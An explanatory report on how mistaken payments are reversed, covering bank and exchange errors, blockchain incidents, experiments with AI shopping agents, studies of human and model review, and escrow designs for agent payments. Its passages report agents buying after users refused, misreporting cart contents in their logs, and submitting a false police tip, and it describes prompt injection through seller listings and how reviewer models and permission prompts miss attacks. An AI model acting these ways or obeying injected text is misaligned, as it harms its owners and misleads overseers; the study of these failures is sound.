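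The 2010 rule gave exchanges some leeway when their own systems malfunctioned, but not when a customer's did. Knight asked the SEC for relief over the following weekend and didn't get it, the Associated Press reported in the Lincoln Daily News (2012). Knight's chief executive, Thomas Joyce, said that "by any definition this was an error" and that he would have liked more flexibility. But the SEC's chair, Mary Schapiro, said in a statement quoted in CMS's *SEC: Statement on Knight Capital Group trading issue* (2012) that clearly defined rules on which trades could be broken had given the market certainty. Joyce was right that it was an error, but nearly every argument for leaving the trades alone was also right, because the people on the other side had done nothing wrong and many had probably traded again since.

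In 2010, some commenters wanted to prevent bad trades instead of cancelling them, and one predicted that price limits would virtually eliminate clearly erroneous trades. US markets later adopted such limits, which block trades outside a band around recent prices, and then cut back the right to cancel. FINRA (2022) proposed making the 2010 pilot permanent while reviewing trades in fewer circumstances. FINRA's current rule, *11892. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities*, excludes most trades between 9:30 a.m. and 4 p.m. from review. At other times, the price of a trade in a single stock has to differ from the reference price by at least a set percentage, from 6% to 20% depending on the stock's price. A FINRA officer generally has to act within 30 minutes of learning about the trade.

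If an agent buys 1,000 shares instead of 100 at the market price of $50, the trade can't be cancelled at any hour, because nothing was wrong with the price. If the agent trades at 7 p.m. and pays $58 for a share that last sold for $50, the trade could qualify for cancellation, because the price is 16% above the last sale and the threshold for a $50 share at that hour is 10%. The rule protects people from absurd prices, but an agent that misunderstands its instructions will usually still pay a normal price.

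In one unusual situation, the settlement date sets the deadline for cancelling trades. Suppose a stock trades from Monday to Wednesday on badly wrong information about how many shares exist. FINRA can cancel all of these trades except those that have reached their settlement date. If it acts on Wednesday evening, it could cancel all three days' trades under a three-day settlement cycle, but only Wednesday's under T+1. The move to T+1 therefore removed some correction time, but only for this kind of error.

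### Citibank's payment to Revlon's lenders

In August 2020 Citibank was handling payments on a $1.8 billion loan to Revlon, the cosmetics company. It meant to send Revlon's lenders $7.8 million in interest but instead sent them more than $900 million of its own money, enough to pay off the outstanding loan, according to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor (2022). Three people had approved the payment. Citibank discovered the error the next day, but wire transfers are final immediately, so all it could do was ask for the money back.

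Choate (2022), a law firm, reports that lenders who had received about $385 million agreed to return it. Others refused to return more than $500 million. Revlon was in financial trouble, and the payment had fully repaid these lenders for a loan they might otherwise never have recovered. All the recipients were easy to find and able to pay, and requests alone brought back roughly 40% of the money.

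People who receive money by mistake usually have to give it back, as Park (2022), one of the appeal judges, wrote in *In re: Citibank August 11, 2020*. That rule favored Citibank, but the lenders relied on an exception called discharge for value. It lets a creditor keep a mistaken payment that discharges a debt it is owed, provided that the creditor didn't cause the payment by misrepresentation and had no notice of the mistake.

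Suppose an agent manages the accounts of a woman and her brother. The woman owes her dentist $300, and the agent mistakenly pays the bill from her brother's account. The dentist doesn't know the money came from the wrong person. Under discharge for value, the dentist can probably keep it, and the brother has to get his money back from his sister.

The exception exists to protect the finality of payments. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2021) quoted an earlier New York decision, *Banque Worms*, which held that such a creditor "should not have to wonder whether it may retain the funds." The district court ruled for the lenders in February 2021. It found that they had no notice of a mistake when the money arrived, so Citibank discovered the error too late, a day after the payment.

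The appeal court reversed the ruling in September 2022 for two independent reasons. First, the lenders had enough warning signs to make them ask questions, since Revlon had given no notice of early repayment and seemed to have no means of making it. Second, the loan wasn't due yet, whereas the debt in *Banque Worms* had been due and payable, as the Second Circuit's *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022) explains. In the dentist example, the brother's claim would be much stronger if the agent had used his money to pay off his sister's entire student loan when she owed only that month's installment.

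Critics of the first ruling argued that it put finality ahead of fairness. Dickinson Law's *“Bank Error in Your Favor” Only Works in Monopoly* (2022), by a lawyer who worked on a brief supporting Citibank's side, counts five publicly reported mistaken wires of hundreds of millions of dollars each since 2014. Citibank eventually won, but it took 25 months, and the result depended on what the lenders should have suspected. If an agent pays an ordinary bill that is due, but from the wrong account, the payee has no reason to suspect a mistake.

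### Errors on a company's own books

Citigroup's mistaken $81 trillion credit shows that an error is much easier to reverse when the money never leaves the institution that made it. One employee missed the error, and so did another official who, according to a second Fortune (2025) article, checked the transaction before it was approved for processing at the start of business the next day. The overnight wait didn't help because nobody looked at the transaction again during it. A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances and caught the error 90 minutes after the credit appeared. Citigroup reversed the credit several hours later and lost nothing.

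Paxos, the stablecoin issuer, made a similar error on October 15, 2025. While moving its own tokens, it created 300 trillion units of PayPal's dollar stablecoin, with a face value more than twice the yearly output of the world economy. It destroyed them about 22 minutes later. The transactions were final on Ethereum, but Paxos, as the issuer, could destroy the tokens because they were still in its own account.

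At Bithumb, a South Korean cryptocurrency exchange, some of the money credited in error did leave the platform. On February 6, 2026, an employee entering prizes for a promotion typed "bitcoin" instead of "won" as the unit. The smallest prize was supposed to be 2,000 won, or about $1.40, but Bithumb credited 249 users with a total of 620,000 bitcoins, worth about $44 billion.

According to Bithumb's apology letter, as reported by Bitcoin News, the credits went out at 7 p.m. The company discovered the error about 20 minutes later and had blocked trading and withdrawals on all the affected accounts by 7:40. About half of the time users had to sell the bitcoins therefore came after Bithumb knew about the error. The Standard's *Crypto firm accidentally sends 44 billion in bitcoins to users* puts the block at 35 minutes and the number of customers at 695.

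Bithumb could take most of the bitcoins back because they were only entries in its own ledger, which it could delete without anyone's consent. The Asia Business Daily's *Bithumb's Mistaken Bitcoin Payout Sparks Controversy Over 'Book Entry' Trades* explains that exchanges like Bithumb record trades internally, without moving anything on the blockchain. Financial News (2026) reports that Bithumb had credited users with about 15 times as many bitcoins as it held.

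Recovery became slower and less certain as the money moved further away.

- **Still in the users' accounts:** Bithumb took back 618,212 bitcoins, or 99.7% of the total, the same day.
- **Sold to other customers:** Users had sold 1,788 bitcoins before the block. Bithumb covered these from its own holdings. By the next day it had recouped 93% of them and was still missing 125, according to Report's *South Korea's Bithumb mistakenly sends 620,000 bitcoins to users* (2026).
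- **In the hands of people who refused to pay:** Most recipients eventually returned what they owed, but some said they had no obligation to. In April, Bithumb asked a court to freeze 7 bitcoins, as The Block's *Bithumb turns to legal action to recover lost bitcoin* (2026) reports.

Bithumb sued four users in March. According to 박 (2026), in *빗썸 5억원 손배소 내년 1월 속행⋯오지급 반환소송도 마지막 1심 선고*, it has won three of the cases, and the judgments are final. The ruling in the largest case, a claim for about 430 million won, is due on January 19, 2027, more than 11 months after the error. The four claims add up to about 644 million won, a little over $400,000. According to 홍 (2026), in *빗썸 '비트코인 오지급' 1심 승소...법조계 "가상자산, 부당이득 반환 대상 재확인"*, lawyers had expected Bithumb to win because Korean courts had already recognized the economic value of virtual assets.

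Reversing the credits didn't undo the harm to bystanders. As recipients sold, the price of bitcoin on Bithumb fell 10% to 22% below the price on other exchanges, and some customers sold at the low price. Bithumb paid about 2.5 billion won in compensation, nearly four times the amount it is suing over.

Regulators concluded that exchanges should notice such errors sooner and be able to stop them at once, but none of their measures delays ordinary payments. The Financial Services Commission's *Real-Time Balance Reconciliation and Enhanced Internal Control Required for Virtual Asset Exchanges* (2026) found that three of the five big exchanges compared their ledgers with their real holdings only once every 24 hours. The commission now requires a comparison every five minutes, an automatic "kill switch" that halts transactions when the gap is large, and a second person to check payments that staff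 enter by hand. The Bank of Korea, the central bank, recommended similar measures, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Bithumb Bitcoin Mistaken Payment Incident*. An earlier statement, the Financial Services Commission's *FSC Holds Meeting to Review Situations over Bithumb's Erroneous Payouts* (2026), set out a plan to make exchanges strictly liable for users' losses from such errors.

An agent's owner could copy the five-minute comparison by checking what the agent has spent against what she expected it to spend. But Citigroup, Paxos and Bithumb recovered easily because they controlled the ledgers on which they had made their mistakes. An owner whose agent overpays a supplier doesn't control the supplier's account, so her position is closer to Citibank's with Revlon's lenders.

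### Two waiting periods on Ethereum

On June 17, 2016, a thief took about 3.6 million ether, then worth more than $50 million, from The DAO, an investment fund run by a program on Ethereum. The program paid out each withdrawal before updating the balance, so the thief could withdraw the same money repeatedly. People noticed while the theft was still going on, but nobody had the power to stop the program.

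The thief couldn't spend the ether yet because the program treated the theft as an investor's departure, and its rules kept a departing investor's money in a new fund for at least 27 days. This delay gave Ethereum's developers and users time to argue about what to do, though the rule's designers hadn't meant it to catch thieves. The developers dropped a plan to freeze the stolen ether after finding that it would expose the network to attack. On July 20, most of the network switched to a new version of the software that moved the ether to a program from which the investors could withdraw it.

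This was a drastic way to correct an error. Opponents argued that a blockchain is worthless if a majority can rewrite it when they dislike the result. Some of them kept running the old version, which still exists as Ethereum Classic, and on that version the thief kept the money. The rescue required both the delay and the large amount at stake. Thousands of people had invested in The DAO, but nobody would rewrite a blockchain because one person's agent had sent $4,000 instead of $400.

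At Compound, by contrast, the delay held up the correction. In late September 2021, the lending service adopted a faulty update, and its program began paying some users far too many of its COMP tokens. People noticed within hours, but every change to the program required a proposal, a vote and a timelock, which together took about seven days, and nobody had an emergency switch for these payments. A few days later, someone triggered a routine function that sent the faulty program about $68 million more in tokens. More than a week passed before a correction took effect.

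Compound's founder, Robert Leshner, asked users to return 90% of the tokens and keep the rest as a reward. He threatened to report the others to the tax authorities, and later apologized for the threat. Some users returned the tokens and others kept them.

The faulty update had gone through the same vote and timelock as the correction. Reviewers had days to find the error and missed it, just as nobody caught Citigroup's $81 trillion error during the overnight wait. The timelock then delayed the repair. If an owner puts a 24-hour timelock on her agent's payments, she should therefore be able to revoke the agent's permission immediately, since the delay is useful only if she can stop payments before it ends.

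### Mistakes by AI agents

The best-known mistaken transfer by an AI agent is poorly documented. Nik Pash built Lobstar Wilde, a trading agent, to turn $50,000 of cryptocurrency into $1 million. In February 2026, a user on the social network X asked it for 4 SOL (the Solana blockchain's currency, then worth a few hundred dollars in total) for his uncle's medical treatment. The agent sent him about 52.4 million LOBSTAR, a token associated with the agent itself. The transfer became final within seconds, after which only the recipient could return the tokens.

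News reports give different figures for the loss. Sikder (2026), in *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet*, values the tokens at about $250,000 at the time of the transfer. Others put them at about $440,000, probably because the price rose quickly afterwards. The recipient could not have got either amount by selling everything at once. Whale Alert's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent ~53M LOBSTAR* (2026) reports that he sold some of the tokens for about $40,000.

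The blockchain records the transfer but not why the agent made it, and there are two competing explanations. ForkLog cites an X user's theory that the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens, worth about 4 SOL, and misread a number by a factor of 1,000. The Bitcoin Street Journal's *AI agent Lobstar Wilde accidentally gifts $441K in memecoins to user* (2026) attributes the transfer to a crash that erased the agent's memory of what it already owned, so it mistook its whole holding for a recent purchase. The token also gained a lot of publicity and its price rose about 32%, which is a reason to treat the story with some caution.

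The two explanations call for different safeguards. If the agent misread a number, a simple program that compared the transfer's value with the 4 SOL requested would have blocked it. If the agent had lost its memory, it would probably have approved the transfer again when asked to check it an hour later, because it would still have been wrong about what it owned. A fixed limit on each transfer would have worked in both cases.

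The agent kept running after the error and, over the next few hours, gave other users tokens worth $500 for tasks such as throwing a stone into a river.

Another case involved no money, but it is one of the few that show how long an agent's error took to detect. In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, an AI model made by Anthropic, submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report the incident, a delay that the police called "unacceptable". If the agent had made a mistaken card payment instead, two months would have left time for a chargeback. It would have been about the limit for returning an unauthorized consumer ACH debit, and far too late for a reversing entry. One incident can't establish an average, and the two months include reporting time as well as detection time. Payments also appear on a statement, while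 an agent's actions on an outside website may leave nothing in its owner's accounts to prompt a check.

### The cases side by side

The times run from the start of the error.

| Case | Time to notice | Time available to reverse it | Who could reverse it | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 2012: unwanted trades | Minutes; 45 minutes to stop | About 30 minutes after detection | Exchanges, if the price was far enough off | Trades in six stocks; Knight lost over $460 million |
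| The DAO, 2016: theft of 3.6 million ether | Hours at most | At least 27 days | Ethereum's users, by rewriting its records | Nearly all, but not on Ethereum Classic |
| Citibank, 2020: over $900 million to Revlon's lenders | The next day | None; the wires were final | The lenders, or a court | About $385 million by request; over $500 million more after a two-year lawsuit |
| Compound, 2021: excess tokens | Hours | None for tokens already paid; over a week to stop more | The recipients | Part |
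| Citigroup, 2024: $81 trillion credit | 90 minutes after posting | Until money left the bank | Citigroup | All |
| Paxos, 2025: $300 trillion in tokens | Within 22 minutes | While Paxos held the tokens | Paxos | All |
| Bithumb, 2026: 620,000 bitcoins | 20 minutes; 40 to block accounts | Until users sold or withdrew them | Bithumb, then the recipients or a court | 99.7% the same day; most of the rest later |
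| Lobstar Wilde, 2026: 52.4 million tokens | Unclear | Seconds | The recipient | None reported |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, 2026: false police tip | Up to two months | No payment involved | No payment involved | No payment involved |

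## Experiments: how often agents err, who notices and what can be undone

In experiments, unlike in real cases, researchers know in advance which purchases or actions are wrong, so they can measure what share of agents' mistakes people catch. But most experiments use invented shops and no real money, so they don't test whether a seller would give a refund.

### Buying the wrong item

*Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde, 2026) tested eight fairly small AI models as shopping assistants in a simulated store with 10,000 products. Another model played the customers, each of whom had a hidden shopping list. In 100 general shopping trials per model, the final cart matched the list exactly 30% to 57% of the time, depending on the model.

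Many of these failures would have cost the customer nothing. The lowest-scoring model, for example, ran out of turns before completing the order in 63% of its trials. Unwanted items are a bigger problem, because the customer pays for them. One model found 85% of what customers wanted, more than any other, but about 11% of what it put in their carts was unwanted.

More capable systems do better. *RealWorldShop* (2026) reports that success on clearly stated requests for a single item rose from 65% with a basic model to 91% with a complete shopping agent, and success on ambiguous requests rose from 60% to 85%. Even a 9% failure rate is far above the 0.5% in the earlier detection example, though a failed task isn't always a bad payment, as the unfinished carts show.

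Agents often pick the wrong item because they don't check its details. *Shopping Companion* (2026) classifies 69 failed shopping runs. In 27 of them, the agent assumed a product had a feature, such as being safe for pets, without confirming it, usually because the product's title suggested it. As with the wrong water filter, a chargeback would be unlikely if the listing was accurate.

In other cases the agent buys too soon. *ShopSimulator* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, and found that nearly 80% of its errors at the final purchase step came from buying without confirming the details or after the user had explicitly refused. Requiring confirmation before payment would target these errors.

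### Wrong prices and repeated orders

Agents seem to make fewer mistakes about prices than about product features. In Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde's store, 1% to 5% of the models' statements about prices, stock and totals were wrong, compared with 5% to 25% of their statements about features. But prices in that store never changed, and the agent could look them up directly.

An agent can also quote every price correctly and still pay too much. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft in which customers' agents ordered from agents representing restaurants and contractors. Between 60% and 100% of the time, the customers' agents took the first offer they received, and they rarely took the third. More choice didn't help either. When GPT-5, set to do very little reasoning, got 100 search results instead of three, its customers' total gain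 fell by 44%. These models are now old, but an owner whose agent overpays this way today would still have no claim, because the seller charged the agreed price.

The agents in this market could search, send messages, make offers and pay, but they couldn't ask for a refund. The researchers mention refunds only as something they could add later.

In 2025, Anthropic's Project Vend had the company's Claude model run a small shop in its office with real money. The agent sold some goods for less than they cost, let staff talk it into discounts, and for a while told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. The shop did better in a later phase, with newer models and stricter procedures. The sums were small, and the customers were colleagues who enjoyed testing the agent, so the results don't reliably show how much an ordinary shop would lose.

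No one seems to have published a rate for duplicate orders. Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde's method would count an unwanted second unit as over-purchase, along with any other unwanted item. Each of their trials starts with an empty cart, so the agent has no earlier orders to forget. Longer simulations are better suited to finding duplicate orders. In Vending-Bench, a 2025 test from Andon Labs, models ran a simulated vending-machine business over a long period, and some runs went wrong because the model forgot its orders or misread delivery schedules. An agent that has forgotten an order could easily place it again.

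### Manipulation by sellers

Bansal and colleagues also let sellers cheat. Some listings claimed fake awards or invented reviews, some warned of food poisoning at competitors, and some contained text disguised as system instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. When listings contained the disguised instructions, GPT-4o and two small open models often sent every payment to the cheating seller.

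Newer models resist such instructions better, at least in one large test. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the test, which the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs. Testers hid malicious instructions in material the agents would read, making ten attempts at each of 72 scenarios. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as leaked data or financial fraud. No attack succeeded against three Claude models running with an automatic reviewer. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.8% succeeded when the model ran with a similar reviewer and 19% when it had full access and no reviewer.

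Anthropic sells Claude and chose to publish the comparison, but the testers had tuned the attacks against an older Claude model, which should have favored OpenAI's model if anything. The test covers only hidden commands, so it gives little indication of whether these models would believe a fake restaurant award.

### How far simulated shops can be generalized

Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde's store has no deliveries, returns or competing listings. Their simulated customer has an exact target product and sometimes gives the agent its full name after a failed search. A real customer might give up instead, so the simulation may overstate how well agents perform. It may also understate their performance, because a real customer would often accept a similar product that the test counts as wrong.

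Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde cite a study in which swapping only the model that simulated the customer changed an agent's success rate by nearly nine percentage points. Simulated shops are therefore more useful for finding out which errors agents make than for estimating how many real payments will go wrong.

### Do people notice?

The studies below measure whether people notice an agent's error while they are already reviewing its work. Noticing an error then should be easier than in daily life, where the owner first has to remember to look. None of the studies measures how long an owner takes to notice a mistaken purchase, which is an input to the earlier detection model.

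Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched 12 people use a web-browsing agent. One task was to put a pizza in an online cart, and one participant also wanted garlic puffs and fries. The participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items as added, but the cart contained only two. In another task, the agent had to compare the cost of annual passes and daily tickets for an aquarium. For six participants, it guessed the price of a child's ticket, and only three of them noticed.

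In a later study, 12 other people each judged eight finished answers, half of them wrong, and spent nearly four minutes on each answer. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers using the agent's ordinary log and 13 of 24 using a redesigned screen that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The new screen saved them some time but made them more confident when they missed an error (4.8 on a seven-point scale, up from 3.6).

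A busy agent might make 1,000 payments in an hour. Reviewing them at four minutes each would take more than 60 hours and, at this rate of detection, would still miss nearly half the errors.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied errors that pass every automatic check, as the traveler's non-refundable room did. They asked 36 people to complete six programming tasks each with an AI coding agent. In two of the six tasks, the agent's code had a hidden defect that the checks didn't catch. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, but they still missed 43 of 71 hidden defects. In 34 of those cases, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

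The participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went into fixing the defect, so the difference doesn't prove that reviewing for longer catches more defects.

Recent experience may also have affected how carefully they checked. In tasks right after an obvious failure, they caught 12 of 24 hidden defects. When one correct task came in between, they caught one of 11. These samples are small, but if shopping works the same way, an owner may check the next purchase carefully after a blunder and stop checking after one good purchase. A reversal window that is long enough while she is suspicious may then be too short a week later.

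### Approving without reading

People may approve a payment even when a hold gives them time to stop it. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, and two of those were purchases.

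Some participants had to approve or refuse each action. Others saw only the actions an AI model flagged. The rest wrote their own rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. The table shows how often people approved the two purchases when the agent asked.

| Purchase nobody had requested | People asked about every action | People asked about flagged actions | People whose own rule was "ask" |
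|---|---|---|---|
| $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |

Writing rules settled little in advance, because 31 of 35 people chose "ask" for spending. It isn't clear why they then approved more purchases than the others. Yan recruited some of them later than the rest, and the three designs differed in several ways. Approval wasn't always a mistake, since some people want travel insurance and none of the participants were spending their own money. Still, the people who were asked about every action took an average of only eight seconds per decision, which is enough time to read a price but not a page of cancellation terms.

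People review permission requests much less carefully after many prompts. Anthropic's announcement describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers worked with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

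The testers were working on someone else's project in a test environment, so they had less to lose than an owner spending her own money. But a dangerous command should be easier to spot than a bad hotel rate. The result is good evidence that repeated prompts wear people down, but it can't be used to estimate how often people would catch a bad purchase.

People may read permission requests less carefully than they think. In a survey reported in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 47.7% of software practitioners said they read these requests carefully, and another 33.6% said they skim them. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's usage data. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate is partly justified. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude shows them before starting work, which suggests that they pay more attention when they can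 see the whole task.

The wording of an approval request matters too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 user reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request showed a technical command without explaining what it would do to the user's files. A payment request that shows only "Hotel, $540" has the same fault, because it leaves out the cancellation terms.

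### A second model as reviewer

Anthropic also gave the 1,053 dangerous commands to its automatic reviewer, a separate model that checks each action before it runs. The reviewer blocked 89% of them. People refused only six of the commands it allowed, so adding their refusals would have raised the share blocked by less than one percentage point.

This is strong evidence that software can review routine actions better than a tired person, although Anthropic was promoting the reviewer when it published the result. The company didn't report how often the reviewer blocked safe commands in the same test. In a harder test with attacks from the safety company Apollo Research, the reviewer missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it.

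In Yan's study, a model flagged all seven unrequested actions, but also three of the 11 that the task required. People who could have stopped the flagged purchases approved 44% of them. Anthropic's reviewer instead blocks the action and makes the agent look for another way or ask the user. This protects an inattentive owner better, but it also stops some legitimate purchases.

A second model has more trouble judging matters of taste. *AgenticShop* (2026) compares automatic and human grading of products that agents chose for particular users, and reports an agreement score of about 0.7, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. In Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde's tests, two AI judges agreed closely on whether an agent had taken the right actions (a correlation of 0.92), but much less on how well it had handled clarifying questions (0.49). A reviewing model is therefore likely to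 be better at catching a duplicate filter order than a hotel the owner won't like.

Any reviewer also needs an accurate record. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) points out that the agent's own record may be the only evidence of the terms a shop displayed when the agent accepted them. In the pizza order, the agent's log listed an item that wasn't in the cart. An error like that could harm an owner's case if she disputes a purchase weeks later. Saving a copy of the checkout page would be safer than relying on the agent's summary.

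### Storing a way to undo each step

Some designers want agents to prepare for mistakes by storing a compensating action with each step, which is a second action that offsets the first, such as cancelling a booking. The cancellation doesn't erase the original step, since the airline still has a record of the ticket and the owner may have to pay a fee or a higher fare to book again.

GoEX, a 2024 research system, was an early version of this idea for AI agents. The GoEX paper argues that people find it easier to judge the result of an action than to check the agent's code beforehand. The system therefore lets the agent act and keeps a way to undo the result. If an action can't be undone, GoEX limits the possible damage in advance by restricting what the agent can do. The later studies of human review weaken the argument somewhat, since people missed many errors in finished work too.

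STRATUS, a 2025 system for repairing faults in cloud computing, reverses a repair that makes things worse and then tries another. Its designers tested it on benchmark faults. Those tests are more relevant to recovery than most, but STRATUS controlled the software it needed to restore, whereas the owner of a payment agent doesn't control a business the agent has paid, such as a hotel.

Fokou (2026), in *PARALLAX*, proposes saving a system's state before any destructive action. The agent can then restore a deleted file from the saved copy, but it can't undo a payment this way, because restoring an old balance in the owner's records wouldn't bring back the money. Fokou ran 280 simulated attacks, and the default setup blocked 98.9% of them. That result concerns prevention, so recovery remains a proposal for payments.

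The closest match to a purchase is the rollback buffer in *enclawed* (Metere, 2026). Each time the agent takes a reversible action, the buffer records the action and its inverse. To undo the last three actions, the program runs their inverses from newest to oldest, because later steps often depend on earlier ones. If one inverse fails, the program logs the failure and continues with the rest.

The buffer can use up to half the computer's memory by default. When it fills up, it drops the oldest records, and the program treats those actions as permanent. The reversal window therefore depends on how much the agent does, not on how much time passes. If each record takes five kilobytes, a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory could hold about 1.6 million of them, so a hotel's cancellation deadline would nearly always pass before the buffer filled up.

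Metere reports that the software passes all 356 of its tests. The tests check that the program behaves as designed, not whether a merchant accepts a cancellation or returns the money. For purchases, this software too is still a proposal, with no measurements of recovery.

### Cancelling a trip in reverse order

Suppose an agent books a flight, then a hotel, then a car, and stores a cancellation for each. The hotel room is again the $540 non-refundable one. The other prices and terms are invented.

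| Booking | Price | Stored cancellation | Money returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight | $420 | Full refund within 24 hours | $420 |
| Hotel | $540 | No refund | $0 |
| Car | $180 | Free until pickup | $180 |

If the agent booked the wrong week and the owner notices the same evening, she tells it to undo everything. It cancels the car first and gets $180 back, then tries the hotel and gets nothing, then cancels the flight and gets $420 back. The owner recovers $600 of the $1,140 she paid, or 53%.

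The hotel step can fail less obviously. If the hotel's website accepts the cancellation but refunds nothing, the program may record a success because the cancellation ran without an error. The owner then loses both the room and the money, when she might have done better to keep the booking and ask the hotel to change the dates. A safer program would check the refund before cancelling and ask her first if it was less than the price.

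Continuing after a failure isn't always right either. Suppose the dates were correct, but the owner had set a limit of $1,000 for the whole trip. Cancelling the car brings the total down to $960, and she could take the bus from the airport. If the program then cancels the flight too, she has paid $540 for a room she can't easily reach. Reversing every step makes sense when none of the bookings is useful, but a partly cancelled trip can be worth less than either the whole trip or no trip.

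Changing the order of the bookings would avoid most of this. The agent could book the flight and the car first, because both are refundable, and show the owner the complete trip with the hotel's terms before paying for the room. If she spots the wrong week within 24 hours, she can cancel both bookings and lose nothing. However, someone else may take the room while she decides.

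## Agent payment systems in use: escrow, refunds and early records

The hotel's hold on the room isn't tied to the payment from the agent's owner, so another guest could take the room while she decides. Escrow can connect the two by having a program keep the money until the hotel confirms the booking, and return it if the hotel doesn't. Developers have designed several kinds of escrow for AI agents, but x402, the agent payment system with the most public records, normally sends the money straight to the seller.

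### An x402 payment, step by step

Coinbase introduced x402 in 2025. According to the Linux Foundation, 40 members have now joined the foundation that develops it.

Suppose an agent buys a weather forecast from a website that charges $0.001 per request, as in an example from x402's *Exact*, a page of the protocol's documentation. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, describe how such a payment works:

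1. The agent requests the forecast.
2. The website replies with the code 402, "Payment Required", and the terms of payment.
3. The agent signs an authorization to transfer $0.001 in a stablecoin, usually USDC. The authorization contains the payer, the recipient, the amount, the period in which it is valid and a number that prevents anyone from using it twice.
4. The agent repeats its request and attaches the signed authorization.
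5. A company called a facilitator checks the authorization, submits it to the blockchain and pays the network fee.
6. The money moves to the website's account, and the website supplies the forecast.

Coinbase's *FAQ* puts settlement at about one second and describes the payment as a push payment that nobody can reverse. The facilitator never holds the money, according to Cloudflare's developer documentation, so it can't help with a refund. Only the seller can return the money, by sending a new payment. The Machine Payments Protocol (MPP), a rival system from Stripe and Tempo Labs, has the same limitation for simple charges. MPP's *Refunds* says that sellers handle refunds outside the protocol.

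The owner can therefore stop an x402 payment only before step 3. The rest of the process takes about a second, so any hold would have to be in the agent's own wallet software.

Two variants of x402 change the timing or the amount of a payment without adding a right to cancel. In one, the agent authorizes a maximum, and the seller charges for actual use. In the other, the agent deposits money once and signs a voucher for each request, and the seller later redeems many vouchers together. The wait before redemption is a settlement lag, because the agent's signature already entitles the seller to the money. But the deposit limits the loss, since an agent with a $5 deposit can't spend more than $5 before someone adds money.

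### Card payments and AP2's signed mandates

An agent that pays by card uses the ordinary card system. For example, the Agentic Commerce Protocol from Stripe and OpenAI standardizes the messages between an agent and a shop, and a payment processor handles the authorization and any refund. The agent's owner therefore keeps the usual chargeback rights and any protection the card network offers against agents' errors.

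To decide who made a mistake, a bank needs to know what the owner allowed. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) creates signed records for this purpose. Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad (2026), in *Agentic Settlement Protocol*, summarize the three kinds:

- An intent mandate records the user's goal and spending limit.
- A cart mandate records what the agent selected.
- A payment mandate records the charge.

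Suppose the owner's intent mandate specifies a refundable room for three nights at no more than $600. If the cart mandate shows a non-refundable room at $540, the agent chose wrongly. If the cart mandate shows a refundable room but the hotel later refuses to refund it, the hotel probably made the mistake, and the owner has a much better case for a chargeback. If the intent mandate didn't require a refundable room, the records support the hotel.

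The mandates help assign blame, but they don't return any money. AP2 works with many payment rails, so an owner who paid by x402 could hold signed proof of her agent's mistake and have no way to reverse the payment.

The records can also cause a duplicate payment if the software handles them badly. Mohammadkhani et al. cite Lan et al., who found that an attacker could reuse a valid AP2 mandate unless the software tied it to the situation in which the user issued it. The owner could then pay $540 twice after approving it once.

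### Escrow with six operations

In 2025, Coinbase and Shopify brought a card-like payment sequence to blockchains with the Commerce Payments Protocol. A program holds the buyer's money in escrow and takes instructions from an operator, such as a payment company. The protocol has six operations.

| Operation | What happens to the money | Who starts it |
|---|---|---|
| Authorize | It moves from the buyer to escrow for a limited time | The operator, with the buyer's signed permission |
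| Capture | It moves from escrow to the seller, less a fee | The operator |
| Charge | Authorize and capture happen together, with no wait | The operator, with the buyer's signed permission |
| Void | It returns from escrow to the buyer | The operator |
| Reclaim | It returns from escrow to the buyer after the time limit | The buyer |
| Refund | The buyer gets money back after capture, from the seller or another agreed source | The operator, before a deadline |

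The buyer can act alone only by using reclaim after the time limit has passed. An owner who notices a mistake one minute after authorization has to ask the operator to void the payment. This protects her less than a hold she can cancel herself, but much more than a recall, because the seller can't spend the money while it is in escrow.

The x402r project combined this escrow with x402 and added refund periods and an arbiter for disputes. On May 13, 2026, the x402 Foundation merged a version of the idea into its specification (A1igator, 2026, *Add authCapture scheme specification*). The seller can leave the money in escrow until a later capture or receive it at once, with a refund still possible. According to the draft text, *Scheme*, x402's basic form has no built-in way to return funds. Escrow remains optional, and an agent can use it only with sellers that offer it.

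### The Agentic Settlement Protocol

The Commerce Payments Protocol doesn't specify how the operator should know that a hotel has accepted a booking. It also doesn't coordinate the escrow's time limit with the hotel's limit for holding the room, so the money could stay in escrow after the hotel has released the room, or the hotel could still be holding the room after the buyer has taken the money back.

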